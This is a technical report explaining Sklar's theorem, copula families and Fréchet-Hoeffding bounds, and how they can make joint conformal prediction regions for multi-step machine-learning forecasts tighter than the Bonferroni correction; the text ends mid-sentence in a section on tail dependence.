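# Sklar's theorem and copulas: joint prediction regions for machine-learning models

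## Why an error bar for each step does not bound the whole forecast

A copula is a function that describes how several uncertain quantities depend on one another, separately from how uncertain each one is. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint probability distribution can be split into the separate distributions of its variables and a copula that connects them. Statisticians, and later financial analysts, used copulas to model quantities that move together. Since 2021, machine-learning researchers have also used them to combine the error bounds for each step of a forecast into one region that should contain the actual values at every step with a stated probability.

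A model might predict a vehicle's position along a road at ten future moments, with an interval for each prediction that contains the true position 90% of the time. If the ten errors were independent, the intervals would all contain the true positions with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The vehicle would leave at least one interval on roughly two trips out of three, so a system that planned a safe path around these intervals would be wrong far more often than 10% of the time.

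Errors along a path are seldom independent. A vehicle that brakes sooner than the model predicted is behind its predicted position at the fourth moment and still behind at the fifth, so misses come in runs and more trips have no misses than if the errors were independent. If all ten errors are large on the same trips, all ten intervals hold together on 90% of trips. If each trip instead misses exactly one interval, with the misses spread evenly over the ten steps, every interval still holds on 90% of trips, but no trip stays inside all ten. Ten 90% intervals are therefore compatible with any joint probability from 0 to 90%. In *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021) measured a case in between, using electrical brain recordings forecast ten steps ahead. Single steps stayed inside their intervals 85.5% to 91.6% of the time, but whole forecasts did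 so only 59.4% of the time.

### Coverage, quantiles and the two meanings of "marginal"

The cumulative distribution function of an uncertain quantity S is F(s) = P(S ≤ s), the probability that S is at or below s. The quantile of S at level τ is the smallest s for which F(s) is at least τ. For a list of numbers, F(s) is the share of entries at or below s. In the list 1, 2, 4, 7, 9, the quantile at level 0.6 is 4, because three of the five entries are at or below 4.

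Suppose a forecast has k steps, and α is the allowed chance that at least one step misses. Per-step coverage is the probability that the true value at one step falls inside that step's interval. Joint coverage is the probability that this happens at all k steps, and the aim is for it to be at least 1 − α. Coverage alone is easy to get, since an infinitely wide interval always contains the true value. In *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Time Series Forecasting*, Sun and Yu (2022) therefore judge a method by whether its region reaches the stated coverage and by its efficiency, meaning how small the region is when it does.

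The word "marginal" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In work on copulas, a marginal distribution is the distribution of one variable taken alone. In work on prediction intervals, marginal coverage is coverage averaged over all inputs and all draws of the data. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) uses both meanings within a few pages. From here on, this report uses "one-variable distribution" for the first and "average coverage" for the second.

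### Split conformal prediction for a single target

A neural network's own estimate of its uncertainty carries no guarantee, so the 90% interval at each step comes from split conformal prediction, which provides one. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2002, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives its full theory. For one target, such as the vehicle's position at the first future moment, the method has four steps.

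1. Hold out n examples, the calibration set, and train the model f on other data.
2. For each calibration example compute a nonconformity score, a number saying how far the true outcome lies from the prediction. The usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the n scores and let q be the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, return the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

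Held-out examples are needed because a model fits its training data more closely than new data, so using errors on the training data would make q too small.

With n = 9 and α = 0.1, (1 − 0.1) × 10 = 9, so q is the ninth smallest of nine scores, which is the largest. If the nine errors in metres are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 2.0 metres. It fails only if the new vehicle's error exceeds all nine earlier ones. Nothing distinguishes the new error from the other nine, so it is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks and is the largest with probability 1/10. The interval therefore holds with probability 9/10.

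In general, let r = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The interval contains the new outcome when the new score is no larger than the r-th smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is at most r. Every rank from 1 to n + 1 is equally probable, so the coverage is r/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). This assumes that no two scores tie, but ties can only raise the coverage. The coverage does not depend on the quality of the model, because a poor model has large errors on the calibration set and therefore receives a wider interval.

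The n + 1 in the formula counts the new example along with the n calibration examples. With ten calibration scores, the ordinary 90% quantile is the ninth smallest, and an interval of that half-width would contain the new outcome with probability 9/11, about 82%. The conformal rule uses the tenth smallest, which raises the probability to 10/11, about 91%. With eight scores, the rule requires the ninth smallest, which does not exist. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets q to infinity in that case, so the interval becomes the whole line. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) calls a pair of n and α feasible only when the required rank does not exceed n, which means n ≥ 1/α − 1. A 90% interval therefore needs at least nine calibration examples.

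### Exchangeability and the limits of average coverage

The phrase "equally likely to hold any rank" relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and test examples is equally probable. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the usual one of independent draws from a single distribution, because it also holds for draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent. It fails when the new example comes from different conditions, for instance when engineers calibrate on dry roads and the vehicle then drives on ice.

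Successive positions of one vehicle are not exchangeable, because their order carries information. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each whole series as a single example. The steps within a trajectory may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the trajectories themselves are exchangeable. Anyone with only one long series needs other methods, which have weaker guarantees.

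Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only about average coverage, and actual coverage can vary around that average in two ways. One is that it depends on which calibration examples are drawn. Once a particular set of nine examples has been used to set q, the coverage on future vehicles is a fixed number, which may be well below 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for independent examples without ties, and with (1 − α)(n + 1) a whole number, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For n = 9, the chance of coverage below 80% is 0.8^9, or 13%. For n = 999, the standard deviation is under one percentage point, and coverage practically never falls below 80%.

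The other kind of variation is between inputs. An interval with the same half-width everywhere may cover the outcome nearly always on motorways but much less often at junctions. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports an example from predicting the opinions of 4,591 US survey respondents on the effects of AI. Over 100 random splits of the data, the strongest model's prediction sets covered 90.5% of people overall, but coverage in the twelve groups by race and education ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%. Within a single split, the best- and worst-covered groups differed by 13.5 percentage points on average, though small test groups inflate that figure.

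In principle, calibrating each group separately guarantees coverage for each group, but Rafe and Das found that it widened the gap to 14.7 points because the smallest group had only 32 calibration examples. Such refinements cannot give a useful guarantee for every individual input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage 1 − α at each input, whatever the data distribution, must return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α.

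### The Bonferroni correction and CF-RNN

Split conformal prediction secures one step at a time. The oldest way to get from there to the whole forecast is the Bonferroni correction: cover each of the k steps at level 1 − α/k instead of 1 − α. The proof is one line, by Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their probabilities:

P(some step misses) ≤ P(step 1 misses) + … + P(step k misses) ≤ k × α/k = α.

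The bound has no term for how the misses depend on one another, so it holds whether the errors are independent, move together, or follow any other pattern.

Stankevičiūtė and colleagues applied this to forecasting in CF-RNN (conformal forecasting recurrent neural network). A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time. They run a trained network on each of the n calibration series and record the absolute error at each of the k future steps. For each step, they sort the n errors and use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/k)⌉-th smallest as the half-width of that step's interval. For a new series, the k intervals centred on the predictions all contain the true values with probability at least 1 − α. The procedure needs no retraining. The intervals can differ in width from step to step, but a given step has the same width for every series.

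Their theorem requires the network to output all k predictions at once, rather than feeding each prediction back in to obtain the next. *EMForecaster* (2025), a forecasting model for wireless networks that uses the same correction, also states this requirement. The coverage bound holds without it, because a network that feeds its own outputs back in is still a fixed function of the input series. Its errors at any given step are therefore exchangeable across series, and Boole's inequality then gives the bound. Sun proves the same result without the requirement.

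The drawback of the correction is that it requires a higher level at each step. A joint target of 90% over ten steps requires 99% per step. Sun gives two more examples for a joint target of 95%, which requires 99% per step over five steps and 99.75% over twenty.

Higher coverage at each step requires more calibration data. A 99% interval needs at least 99 calibration examples, while a 90% interval needs nine. With exactly 99 examples, the half-width of the 99% interval is the largest calibration error, which is very unstable. Over a long horizon, a small calibration set can be too small to give finite intervals at all. For daily COVID-19 cases in British districts, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues forecast 50 steps ahead with 100 calibration series. At α = 0.1, the formula then requires the 101st smallest of 100 errors, which does not exist. Their theorem therefore does not apply to the finite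 intervals they report for that data, which covered 89.7% of forecasts.

Raising the coverage of each interval also makes it wider, by an amount that depends on how often large errors occur. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 99% interval is 57% wider than a 90% interval. If the size of the error follows an exponential distribution, where large errors are more common, the 99% interval is exactly twice as wide.

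Whether the extra width is wasted depends on the dependence between steps. Boole's inequality adds up the misses of the separate steps, so a trip on which the vehicle brakes early and leaves five intervals in a row counts five times, though it is one failed forecast. When misses never overlap, there is no double counting and the correction is exact. (That worst case is also the lower bound which every copula obeys.) With independent errors, overlaps are rare and almost nothing is lost. With errors that are large on the same trips, nearly all of the correction is unnecessary. For ten steps, a joint target of 90% and normal errors, the figures are:

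| Dependence between the ten errors | Per-step coverage needed | Half-width, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Misses never overlap | 99% | 2.58 |
| Independent | 98.95% | 2.56 |
| All large or all small together | 90% | 1.64 |

The half-width in the last row is 36% smaller than in the first. Because this reduction applies at each of ten steps, the ten-dimensional box that the intervals span has about one ninetieth of the volume. For the brain recordings, intervals of roughly 90% gave 59.4% joint coverage, which is between what independent and completely dependent errors would give. After the Bonferroni correction, the same forecasts reached 96.5% against a target of 90%, so those intervals were wider than necessary. How much narrower can the intervals be when the dependence between the errors is known, or when it must be estimated from only a few hundred calibration examples?

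## Sklar's theorem and its precursors, 1940 to 1959

Answering that question requires describing how the errors at different steps depend on one another, separately from how large the errors are at each step. Statisticians were looking for such a description long before conformal regions existed. In 1940 Wassily Hoeffding, writing in German, developed a theory of correlation whose measures stay the same when a variable's scale changes. The ordinary correlation coefficient can change when the rescaling is nonlinear. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, the correlation between X and its square is 0.97 rather than 1, although each determines the other exactly and both rank all outcomes in the same order. Hoeffding first rescaled every variable to be uniform on a fixed interval, then studied the joint distribution of the rescaled variables.

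In 1951, Maurice Fréchet considered which joint distributions two variables can have when the distribution of each is known. He showed that there are infinitely many, and he found the highest and lowest values that their joint distribution function can take at any point. He gave no general formula for these joint distributions, as Nataf noted in *Détermination des distributions de probabilités dont les marges sont données* (1962). Sklar supplied one in 1959, in reply to a query from Fréchet, in a three-page paper written in French and without proofs. Later, Sklar (1973), in *Random Variables, Joint Distribution Functions, and Copulas*, set out the lemmas behind the result and explained that a copula is so named because it couples a joint distribution to its one-variable distributions.

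### The definition of a copula

A copula of k variables is a function C that takes k numbers u_1, …, u_k between 0 and 1, returns a number between 0 and 1, and has three properties:

1. C(u_1, …, u_k) = 0 whenever any of the u_j is 0.
2. C(1, …, 1, u_j, 1, …, 1) = u_j for every j.
3. C gives every box inside the unit cube a probability of at least 0. For two variables and a box running from a_1 to b_1 and from a_2 to b_2, this means C(b_1, b_2) − C(a_1, b_2) − C(b_1, a_2) + C(a_1, a_2) ≥ 0. For k variables the sum runs over all 2^k corners, with a minus sign wherever an odd number of coordinates are at their lower end.

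These properties hold exactly when C is the joint cumulative distribution function of k variables U_1, …, U_k, each of them uniform between 0 and 1:

C(u_1, …, u_k) = P(U_1 ≤ u_1, …, U_k ≤ u_k).

In a forecast, u_j is the per-step level at step j and C(u_1, …, u_k) is the resulting joint coverage. For the vehicle with ten 90% intervals, C(0.9, …, 0.9) is the share of trips on which all ten intervals contain the true values.

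### The theorem and its proof

Let X_1, …, X_k be uncertain quantities with joint distribution function F(x_1, …, x_k) = P(X_1 ≤ x_1, …, X_k ≤ x_k), and let F_1, …, F_k be their one-variable distribution functions. Sklar's theorem has two directions. In one, a copula C exists such that

F(x_1, …, x_k) = C(F_1(x_1), …, F_k(x_k))

for all x_1, …, x_k, and if every F_j is continuous, there is only one such copula. In the other, anyone may choose any k one-variable distribution functions and any copula, and the right-hand side is then a joint distribution function with exactly those one-variable distributions. Together the two directions answer Fréchet: to list every joint distribution with the one-variable distributions F_1, …, F_k, keep those fixed and run through all the copulas.

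The proof for continuous variables uses the probability integral transform. If X has a continuous distribution function F, then F(X) is uniform between 0 and 1. Applying F replaces an error by its quantile level. If errors at one step follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one metre, then F(s) = 1 − e^(−s), so an error of 0.69 metres becomes 0.5 and one of 2.30 metres becomes 0.9. To see why F(X) is uniform, take any u strictly between 0 and 1. Since F is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, it equals u at some point. Let x be the largest such point. Then F(X) ≤ u exactly when X ≤ x, so P(F(X) ≤ u) = P(X ≤ x) = F(x) = u.

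Now set U_j = F_j(X_j) for each j, and let C be the joint distribution function of U_1, …, U_k. It is a copula because each U_j is uniform. Whenever X_j ≤ x_j, it is also true that U_j ≤ F_j(x_j). Both events have probability F_j(x_j), so one can happen without the other only with probability zero. Therefore

F(x_1, …, x_k) = P(X_j ≤ x_j for all j) = P(U_j ≤ F_j(x_j) for all j) = C(F_1(x_1), …, F_k(x_k)).

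When every F_j is continuous, only one copula C satisfies the equation. Each F_j then takes every value strictly between 0 and 1, so the equation determines C at every point inside the cube. Because every copula is continuous, these values also determine C on the boundary.

For the converse, draw U_1, …, U_k from the copula C, and let X_j be the quantile of F_j at level U_j. By the definition of a quantile, X_j ≤ x_j exactly when U_j ≤ F_j(x_j), so the joint distribution of the X_j is C(F_1(x_1), …, F_k(x_k)). This argument does not need continuity, and it also gives a way to simulate dependent variables. Nataf's 1962 construction is similar. It starts with any joint distribution and replaces each coordinate with the value at the same quantile level of the desired marginal distribution.

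The existence of C takes more work when some single values have positive probability, because F_j then jumps over some numbers and F_j(X_j) is no longer uniform. Sklar's lemmas deal with this through the inequality

|F(x_1, …, x_k) − F(y_1, …, y_k)| ≤ |F_1(x_1) − F_1(y_1)| + … + |F_k(x_k) − F_k(y_k)|.

If two points have the same values of F_1, …, F_k, the right-hand side is zero, so F is the same at both. F therefore depends on x_1, …, x_k only through F_1(x_1), …, F_k(x_k), which defines C at every combination of values that the F_j take. The last lemma extends C to the remaining combinations, and there are generally many such extensions.

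### Reading a copula off a joint distribution

For continuous variables, turning the equation round gives the copula directly:

C(u_1, …, u_k) = F(F_1⁻¹(u_1), …, F_k⁻¹(u_k)),

where F_j⁻¹(u) is the quantile of X_j at level u. Suppose that on each trip a disturbance A, such as heavy traffic, affects all steps, while a disturbance B_j affects step j alone, and that the error S_j is the larger of A and B_j. Let all the disturbances be independent and uniform between 0 and 1 metre. The error at step j is at most s when both A and B_j are, so F_j(s) = s², and the quantile at level u is √u. For two steps, both errors stay within their limits when A is below the smaller limit and each B_j is below its own:

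F(s_1, s_2) = min(s_1, s_2) × s_1 × s_2.

Putting √u_1 and √u_2 in place of s_1 and s_2 gives

C(u_1, u_2) = √(u_1 × u_2 × min(u_1, u_2)).

Two 90% intervals then both contain the true values with probability 0.9^1.5, or 85.4%, compared with 81% for independent errors. For k steps at a common level u, the joint probability is C(u, …, u) = u^((k+1)/2). Ten 90% intervals therefore all contain the true values on 56% of trips, close to the 59.4% that Stankevičiūtė and colleagues measured on brain recordings. Reaching 90% joint coverage over ten steps requires u^5.5 = 0.9, which gives a per-step level of 98.1% instead of Bonferroni's 99%.

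By the converse part of the theorem, errors with a different distribution can have this same copula. If the signed error at each step is normal and the sizes of the errors have the copula above, a 98.1% interval has a half-width of 2.35 standard deviations, compared with 2.58 for a 99% interval. Each interval is 9% narrower, and the ten-dimensional box has about 39% of the volume of the 99% box. Knowing the copula can therefore shrink the region considerably even when the dependence is fairly moderate, but in practice the copula has to be estimated.

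### Why the scale of the errors does not matter

Hoeffding wanted a measure free of scale, and the copula as a whole has this property. Suppose X has a continuous distribution and Y = T(X), where T is strictly increasing. Then Y ≤ T(x) exactly when X ≤ x, so the distribution function of Y at T(x) equals that of X at x. The transformation therefore leaves each outcome's quantile level unchanged. Since the copula is the joint distribution of these levels, it also stays the same, even if each variable has a different strictly increasing transformation. The lecture notes *Copulas* give this as a standard theorem.

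This is convenient for nonconformity scores, because they don't need converting to a common scale before someone studies their dependence. A traffic model may forecast position in metres and speed in metres per second, and its errors ten steps ahead are usually much larger than its errors one step ahead. Absolute and squared errors also have the same copula, because squaring keeps non-negative numbers in order. The copula depends only on how the trips rank by error at each step.

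The copula of errors depends on the score used, and two common operations can change it because they are not increasing transformations of a single score. The first is taking absolute values. Suppose the errors at two steps always have the same size, but a fair coin decides whether their signs match. The signed errors are then uncorrelated, while the absolute errors are identical. The second is dividing each error by a scale that varies with the input, such as the model's uncertainty estimate. This can change which trips rank highest.

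### The bounds on every copula

Every copula lies between two limits, the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds:

max(u_1 + … + u_k − k + 1, 0) ≤ C(u_1, …, u_k) ≤ min(u_1, …, u_k).

The upper bound holds because the steps cannot all be inside their intervals more often than the worst-covered step is. The lower bound is Boole's inequality again. Step j misses with probability 1 − u_j, so the probability that at least one step misses is at most the sum of these, and subtracting that sum from 1 gives u_1 + … + u_k − k + 1.

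The upper bound is itself a copula, the full-dependence copula. Continuous variables have it exactly when each is an increasing function of every other, so that the trips fall in the same order of error at every step. Between the bounds lies the independence copula, u_1 × … × u_k, which continuous variables have exactly when they are independent. Here is the joint coverage of ten intervals at three per-step levels, with the shared-disturbance example for comparison:

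| Per-step level | Lower bound | Independent errors | Shared disturbance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 34.9% | 56.0% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 59.9% | 75.4% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 94.6% | 99% |

The first row accounts for the range in the vehicle example. Ten levels of 0.9 add up to 9, and 9 − 10 + 1 = 0.

With two variables, the lower bound is also a copula, and it describes pairs in which each variable is a decreasing function of the other. With three or more it is not a copula, because three variables cannot all move in opposite directions. For example, on the box from 1/2 to 1 in each of three coordinates, the lower-bound function equals 1 at the corner (1, 1, 1), 1/2 at each of the three corners with exactly one coordinate of 1/2, and 0 at the other corners, so the box would have probability 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. Even so, Sklar's 1973 paper includes the result that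 for every point some copula reaches the bound there, so the bound cannot be raised at any point. With ten levels of 0.9, a copula in which each trip misses exactly one interval reaches the bound.

The Bonferroni correction follows from the lowest possible joint coverage, which is ku − k + 1 when each of k steps has the same level u. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives u = 1 − α/k. Unequal levels guarantee the same minimum joint coverage if their chances of missing add up to α. For ten steps and α = 0.1, a forecaster could allow a 0.5% chance of missing at each of the first five steps and 1.5% at each of the last five, where a very high level would widen the intervals more.

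The Bonferroni correction does not assume independent errors, though people often say it does, because the lower bound holds for every copula. The Šidák correction, named after the statistician Zbyněk Šidák, does assume independence. It sets u^k equal to 1 − α, which gives a per-step level of (1 − α)^(1/k). People probably confuse the two because their levels are so close. For ten steps and a 90% target, Šidák's level is 98.95% and Bonferroni's is 99%. Joint coverage at Šidák's level can fall below the target when misses tend not to occur together, but never below 89.5%.

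### Variables with jumps

The copula is unique only for continuous variables. For example, if two fair coins are each recorded as 0 for tails and 1 for heads, each coin's distribution function takes only the values 0, 1/2 and 1, so Sklar's equation constrains C at just nine points. Eight of them lie on the edge of the unit square, where all copulas agree. The coins' joint distribution therefore determines C at only one interior point, (1/2, 1/2), where its value is the probability of two tails.

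For independent coins that value is 1/4. The independence copula has this value, but Genest and Nešlehová (2007) point out in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data* that the average of the upper and lower bounds has it too, since (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4. That average is the copula of the signed errors described earlier, which always have the same size and agree in sign half the time. Someone who recorded only whether the vehicle was ahead of or behind its predicted position could not distinguish these errors from independent ones, because in both cases the signs would behave like two independent coins.

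Genest and Nešlehová measured the ambiguity with Kendall's tau, a measure of dependence that runs from −1 to 1. It is the probability that two random draws have the same order on both variables, minus the probability that they have opposite orders. For two independent fair coins, their formulas give compatible copulas with tau from −0.75 to 0.75. For any pair of two-valued variables, the range is at least 1 wide. The ambiguity shrinks as single values become less probable. They proved that two compatible copulas differ at any point by at most twice the sum of the largest single-value probability of X and that of Y. This limit is 2 for coins, which is no restriction, but 0.04 if no single value has a probability above 1%. Rounding prediction errors to the nearest centimetre should therefore add little ambiguity.

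The problem is worse for estimation. In a simulation, Genest and Nešlehová drew 10,000 samples of 100 pairs of counts, with means of 1 and 2, from a model whose copula has a single dependence parameter, set to 2. They estimated the parameter from Kendall's tau. Estimates from the underlying continuous values, which are unobserved in practice, averaged 2.04. Three versions of tau that treat ties in the counts differently gave averages of 1.26, 4.36 and 2.21. Adding random noise to the counts to break the ties gave 1.27. The noise makes the data continuous, but their copula spreads the probability of each pair of counts evenly over its own cell of the unit square, and differs from the one that generated the counts. According to *The checkerboard copula and dependence concepts* (2024), every compatible copula spreads the probability of a single value uniformly across the corresponding gap, and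 these copulas differ only in how the spreading in one variable depends on the other variables.

### How far the theorem separates dependence from the rest

Textbooks usually present Sklar's theorem as separating a joint distribution into its one-variable distributions and its dependence. In *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, Geenens (2023) examined the French original, which by then had close to 11,000 citations, and found no theorem in the form that textbooks credit to it. Sklar's first theorem concerns a function defined only at combinations of values that the F_j take, and this function is always unique. He and Berthold Schweizer named it the subcopula in 1974. The next theorem is that the subcopula can be extended to a copula on the whole cube, "in general, in more than one way". A further theorem is the converse. The 1959 paper does not mention that the copula is unique when the variables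 are continuous, though this follows directly because the subcopula then already covers the cube.

Geenens accepts the modern statement of the theorem but objects to what statisticians infer from it. The equation contains no reference to dependence, so reading C as the dependence and the F_j as everything else is an interpretation. He argues that this interpretation holds only if all the variables are continuous, because C is then the joint distribution of uniform variables and has no trace of the original one-variable distributions. If those distributions have jumps, the subcopula exists only on a grid whose position depends on them, and the values of C between the grid points are arbitrary. Geenens considers the loss of separation between the dependence and the one-variable distributions more serious than the non-uniqueness of C, which most critics had named as the main problem. He concludes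 that copula methods for non-continuous variables "miss entirely their own point".

A small calculation supports him. The odds ratio is a standard measure of dependence in a two-by-two table of probabilities. It is the product of the two probabilities of agreement divided by the product of the two probabilities of disagreement. It equals 1 for independent variables, and it does not change when a row or column is multiplied by a constant, which alters only the one-variable distributions. When the shared-disturbance copula joins two variables that are each 0 with probability 1/2, the odds ratio is 5.8. When each variable is instead 0 with probability 0.9, the same copula gives an odds ratio of 21.5, so the dependence changes even though the copula does not.

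Geenens proposes a different way to describe discrete dependence. For a two-by-two table, he keeps the odds ratio and adjusts the table until each variable is evenly split. In the example, each cell where the variables agree then has probability 35.4% in one table and 41.1% in the other, so the tables no longer look alike. *The empirical discrete copula process* (2025) extends this construction to more than two variables and develops ways to estimate it from data. *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (2026) takes a similar approach for variables with two values. It defines when two tables have the same dependence, chooses one standard table from each such class, and only then forms a distribution function from that table.

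Defenders of the usual reading point out that the converse direction of the theorem holds for any one-variable distributions, so a copula model for counts is a legitimate joint distribution. Geenens himself granted this in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (2019). Genest and Nešlehová add that discrete variables inherit many properties of the copula that joins them. If C lies above the independence copula everywhere, the probability that both variables are at or below any given values is at least as high as under independence. With the one-variable distributions fixed, a copula that is larger everywhere also gives a joint distribution function that is at least as large everywhere. In the calculation above, the odds ratio varied from 5.8 to 21.5 but was always above 1. A modeller can choose a copula that gives positive dependence, but cannot control its exact strength.

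A natural choice among the compatible copulas is the one that spreads probability evenly over each cell, which Genest and Nešlehová (2016) recommend in *Copula modeling for discrete data*. It equals the independence copula exactly when the variables are independent, and its Kendall's tau equals that of the original variables. This choice settles the non-uniqueness but does little to separate the dependence from the one-variable distributions, because with ties Kendall's tau depends on those distributions. Two coins that always land alike have a tau of 0.5 if they are fair and 0.18 if they land tails 90% of the time, although the dependence is as strong as possible in both cases.

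The remaining defence is that the problem hardly matters in practice, an opinion that *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016) attributes to Nikoloulopoulos and to Karlis. Whether they are right depends on the use. Interpreting a fitted parameter as the strength of dependence between two counts can be badly misleading. The problem matters less when the goal is the probability that several errors all stay below chosen thresholds q_1, …, q_k. That probability is C(F_1(q_1), …, F_k(q_k)), and every compatible copula gives the same answer because each F_j(q_j) is a value that F_j actually takes. The dispute does not arise for continuous scores, such as absolute errors in metres, because the copula is unique, and Geenens agrees that it describes only the dependence.

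## Copula families and how they are fitted, 1960 to 2009

Absolute errors in metres have only one copula, but a forecaster has to estimate it from calibration data. One way is to count how often the errors are all below given limits at the same time. The other is to assume a formula with one or a few parameters and estimate only those, which takes far less data but gives wrong answers if the formula is wrong. The most common families of formulas are the Gaussian, Student t, Clayton, Gumbel and Frank copulas. They can be nearly the same for typical errors and still differ for large ones, which determine the size of a joint region.

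### The Gaussian and Student t copulas

Every joint distribution contains a copula, so a well-known joint distribution is a convenient place to find one. The Gaussian copula is the copula of jointly normal variables. Let Φ be the distribution function of a standard normal variable, and let Φ_R be the joint distribution function of k such variables with correlation matrix R. Then

C(u_1, …, u_k) = Φ_R(Φ⁻¹(u_1), …, Φ⁻¹(u_k)).

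One can simulate from the Gaussian copula by drawing k normal variables with its correlations and replacing each one by its quantile level. The forecast errors themselves need not be normal, because the copula describes only their quantile levels. Each pair of steps has its own correlation, so a ten-step forecast has 45 of them. The Gaussian copula becomes the independence copula when all the correlations are 0 and the full-dependence copula when they are all 1.

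The Student t copula comes from the multivariate t distribution in the same way. Dividing the k correlated normal variables by the same random quantity √(ξ/ν) gives this distribution, where ξ is the sum of the squares of ν further independent standard normal variables. When ξ is small, all k values grow in magnitude together, as the errors might on a trip through unusual traffic. As ν, the degrees of freedom, increases, the divisor approaches 1 and the t copula approaches the Gaussian one. Schmidt (2006), in *Coping with Copulas*, points out that zero correlation does not make the variables independent here, because they still share the divisor.

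### Clayton, Gumbel and Frank: one function generates the copula

The other three families are Archimedean copulas, which have the form

C(u_1, …, u_k) = φ⁻¹(φ(u_1) + … + φ(u_k)).

The function φ, called the generator, turns each level into a non-negative number. The formula adds these numbers and turns the sum back into a level. For example, with φ(u) = −ln u, adding the logarithms multiplies the levels, which gives the independence copula.

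The generator must be continuous and strictly decreasing, with φ(1) = 0. For two variables, the formula then gives a copula exactly when φ is convex. For k > 2 variables, the condition is stricter. The derivatives of the inverse ψ = φ⁻¹ must alternate in sign up to order k − 2, and the absolute value of the last of these must be decreasing and convex. McNeil and Johanna Nešlehová proved this condition, and *Likelihood inference for Archimedean copulas* (Hofert, Mächler and McNeil, 2011) states it.

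| Copula | Generator φ(u) | C(u_1, u_2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton, θ > 0 | (u^(−θ) − 1)/θ | (u_1^(−θ) + u_2^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ) |
| Gumbel, θ ≥ 1 | (−ln u)^θ | exp(−[(−ln u_1)^θ + (−ln u_2)^θ]^(1/θ)) |
| Frank, θ ≠ 0 | −ln[(e^(−θu) − 1)/(e^(−θ) − 1)] | −(1/θ) ln[1 + (e^(−θu_1) − 1)(e^(−θu_2) − 1)/(e^(−θ) − 1)] |

A larger θ means stronger dependence in all three families, approaching full dependence as θ goes to infinity. Gumbel's copula is the independence copula at θ = 1, and Clayton's and Frank's approach it as θ approaches 0.

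These formulas look arbitrary, but a common cause can produce them. Suppose each trip has a positive random quantity V that affects every step. Let E_1, …, E_k be independent exponential variables with mean 1, and set U_j = ψ(E_j/V). Since ψ is decreasing, U_j ≤ u_j exactly when E_j ≥ V φ(u_j). Given V, this has probability e^(−Vφ(u_j)) at each step, and the steps are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Averaging over V gives

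P(U_j ≤ u_j for all j) = E[e^(−V(φ(u_1) + … + φ(u_k)))] = ψ(φ(u_1) + … + φ(u_k)),

provided that V has a distribution for which E[e^(−Vt)] = ψ(t). *Using a priori knowledge to construct copulas* (2010) derives Clayton's copula from a V with a gamma distribution, and Gumbel's from a V with a positive stable distribution.

The families behave differently because V has a different distribution in each. A large V pushes all the levels towards 1, so every error on that trip is large. Positive stable distributions produce very large values fairly often, so large errors occur together under Gumbel's copula. Gamma distributions seldom produce very large values, but with a small shape parameter they often produce values close to 0, so small errors occur together under Clayton's copula. For Frank's copula with positive θ, V takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, with rapidly falling probabilities. V is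 therefore never close to 0 and rarely very large, so neither the smallest nor the largest errors are strongly linked.

Because V affects all steps in the same way, an Archimedean copula gives every pair of steps the same dependence. Errors one step apart are usually more alike than errors nine steps apart, so this is a serious limitation for long forecasts. (Vine copulas avoid it by using a separate two-variable copula for each pair.)

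### Kendall's tau puts the families on one scale

A Clayton parameter of 2 and a correlation of 0.7 are not directly comparable. The ordinary correlation coefficient does not provide a common scale either, because it also depends on the one-variable distributions. Schmidt gives an example in which two variables always move in opposite directions and both are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms are normal. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between the variables is only −0.018, although the dependence is as strong as possible.

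Kendall's tau, the probability that two random draws agree in order minus the probability that they disagree, depends only on ranks. For continuous variables, the second draw lies below the first on both variables with probability C(U_1, U_2), given the first draw. The two draws can come in either order, so the probability of agreement is twice the average of C(U_1, U_2), and

τ = 4 E[C(U_1, U_2)] − 1,

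where (U_1, U_2) is itself a draw from C. Independence gives 0 and full dependence gives 1.

For an Archimedean copula, this average reduces to an integral over the generator, a result that *Involving copula functions in Conditional Tail Expectation* (2012) credits to Genest and MacKay (1986):

τ = 1 + 4 ∫ φ(t)/φ′(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

For Clayton's generator, φ(t)/φ′(t) = −(t − t^(θ+1))/θ, which integrates to −1/(2(θ + 2)) over [0, 1], so Kendall's τ = 1 − 2/(θ + 2) = θ/(θ + 2). For Gumbel's generator, the ratio is t ln t/θ, which integrates to −1/(4θ), so τ = 1 − 1/θ.

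### Tail dependence

Kendall's tau averages over all draws, so it contains little information about the rare ones where errors are large. Tail dependence measures these separately. The coefficient of upper tail dependence is

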